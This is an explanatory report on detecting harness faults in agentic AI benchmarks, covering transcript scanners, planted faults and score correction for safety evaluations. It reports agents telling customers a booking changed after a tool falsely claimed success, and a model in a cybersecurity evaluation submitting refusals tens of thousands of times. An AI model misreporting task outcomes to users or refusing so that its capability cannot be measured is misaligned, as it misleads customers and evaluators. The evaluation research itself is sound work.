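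Tool failures are particularly hard to find automatically. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had two models scan 895 transcripts for problems such as missing dependencies and broken APIs. People then checked 167 of the transcripts.

| Scanning model | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 74% |
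| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 17% |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the scan flags. These estimates are rough because the checked transcripts contained only ten clear tool failures. Mohl and colleagues suggest that precision was low because failed commands are a normal part of an agent's work, and the scanner often lacked the context to identify which ones mattered. In CORE-Bench, for example, installing software is an intended part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often flagged the resulting difficulties as faults. The scanners also could not detect problems that leave no sign in the transcript. Searching for the signature of a known fault avoids some of this ambiguity because the target is more specific.

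Finding no problems is also weaker evidence when a scanner has low sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a problem that affects 5% of runs, with 95% confidence, requires about 120 transcripts with no detections if the scanner catches half of all cases, and about 350 if it catches 17%.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an audit that relied more on simple counts. Nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity challenges ten times, for a total of 6,390 attempts. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at roughly 800 messages each. They consisted almost entirely of refusals, most of which the model had entered through the answer-submission tool. The harness did not limit submissions, and the model called this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

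The institute also checked the log of parsing errors and found a negligible number, which is some evidence against that kind of harness fault. It validated its AI scans only by spot checks, and it does not know whether the model would have solved more tasks if the model had stopped refusing.

### Planting faults to test the search

Real faults are often too rare to use for measuring how well a search works. According to Mohl and colleagues, a usable estimate of sensitivity takes about 100 confirmed cases, which could mean reading 1,000 transcripts if a problem affects one in ten.

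Planting faults is much quicker. An engineer can add a known fault to a copy of the harness, use that copy for a random half of the runs, and then search all the transcripts without knowing which runs used the faulty copy. The search's sensitivity is the share of affected runs that it flags. Because the runs are assigned at random, the difference in success rate between the halves also estimates how much the fault lowers the score.

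With these figures, the engineer can correct a count from real runs. If a scan with GPT-5.4's accuracy flagged 100 runs, about 16 would contain a real fault. Since the scan catches 74% of faulty runs, the true number of faulty runs would be about 22. This assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, which may be optimistic. Mohl and colleagues planted problems in tasks while developing their scanners, but used only natural cases to measure accuracy.

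### When the agent could have noticed

Researchers also plant faults to test agents, and their conclusions depend on what the agent could see. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,191 such tests on TAU-bench's retail and airline tasks, planting a fault only if the same model had first solved the task without it.

One of their four faults resembles a silent harness error. When the agent tries to change a booking, the tool reports success but leaves the booking unchanged. The agent can discover the problem by looking up the booking again. The table shows when agents saw the unchanged booking and how many relied on the false report at some point, for example by telling the customer that the change had gone through.

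| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the reported result | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Overall, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%), which shows how far the fault spread. Only the first row can show how often agents ignored contrary evidence, and the rate there was 30%.

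The agents decided whether to look, so more careful behaviour could explain part of the difference between the rows. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to check the booking, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

An agent may not use evidence even when it has seen it. Another fault changed the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same tool result. Agents accepted the false date in all 149 runs that could be assessed.

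Noticing the problem also does not undo the damage. In 26 of the 27 runs where agents saw the unchanged booking too late, they had stopped endorsing the false report by the end, but they had already acted on it. He et al. therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing the consequences. A grader that checks the database may give credit only if the agent eventually makes the change.

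Automated judges were unreliable at this analysis too. The best one tested on all the fault types identified the exact step where an agent first relied on false information in only 51% of cases. It also reported reliance in 16 of the 30 runs where the agent had avoided relying on the fault. It tended to treat the presence of a fault as evidence that the fault had affected the agent, and an engineer who finds a fault in a failed run can make the same mistake.

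### Should a capable agent have recovered?

One objection to correcting scores is that real tools fail, so a capable agent should cope with failures. On this view, harness faults are a legitimate part of the test, and removing them makes the benchmark easier and less realistic. The objection has some force, because checking results and trying another approach are clearly useful skills. In Kapoor and colleagues' data, runs in which the agent recovered from an earlier error were about 1.5 to 3 times as likely to succeed as other runs, though this is only a correlation.

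Some faults leave the agent no chance to recover, such as a lost tool call that ends the run, but in the booking example the agent could discover the problem, and the models differed greatly. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked and relied on it in all 30. This difference in behavior is real, but a benchmark meant to measure programming ability should not measure it by accident.

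Whether a score should include a harness's faults depends on how the score will be used. The faults should count when someone is deciding whether to deploy a model in that harness, because users will encounter them, but not when someone is making a claim about the model's ability. Kirgis and colleagues draw a similar distinction for token limits. A limit that stops an agent early distorts a test of general hacking ability, but it is part of the system being tested if the benchmark is meant to measure one model with one harness and budget.

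A benchmark can also test recovery deliberately, which gives its developers control they lack when faults are accidental. They would plant the same faults for every model, make sure each one leaves evidence the agent can find, and report the result separately.

### Low scores in safety evaluations

Underestimating a model's ability matters most when people treat a low score as reassuring. The AI Security Institute uses pass rates in its tests of models before release, and its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that bugs could lead the institute to underestimate what a model can do in the real world. An evaluator who underestimates a model's ability to break into computers may recommend too few safeguards, which is worse than a company losing some customers because it underestimated its model's programming ability.

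Evaluation faults can lower scores substantially. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% and overly strict answer ranges in CORE-Bench that understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%.

The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model that kept refusing could solve the tasks it had not attempted. This is better than counting the refusals as inability, because a malicious user might find a way around them.

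Evaluators can treat failures affected by a harness fault as unknown results, like episodes that never reached a grader. If a model solves 40% of tasks and a fault affected another 15% that it failed, the evaluator can say only that the model might have solved anywhere from 40% to 55% without the fault. If a developer must add safeguards at 50%, the evaluator needs to rerun the affected tasks before reporting that the model falls below that level.
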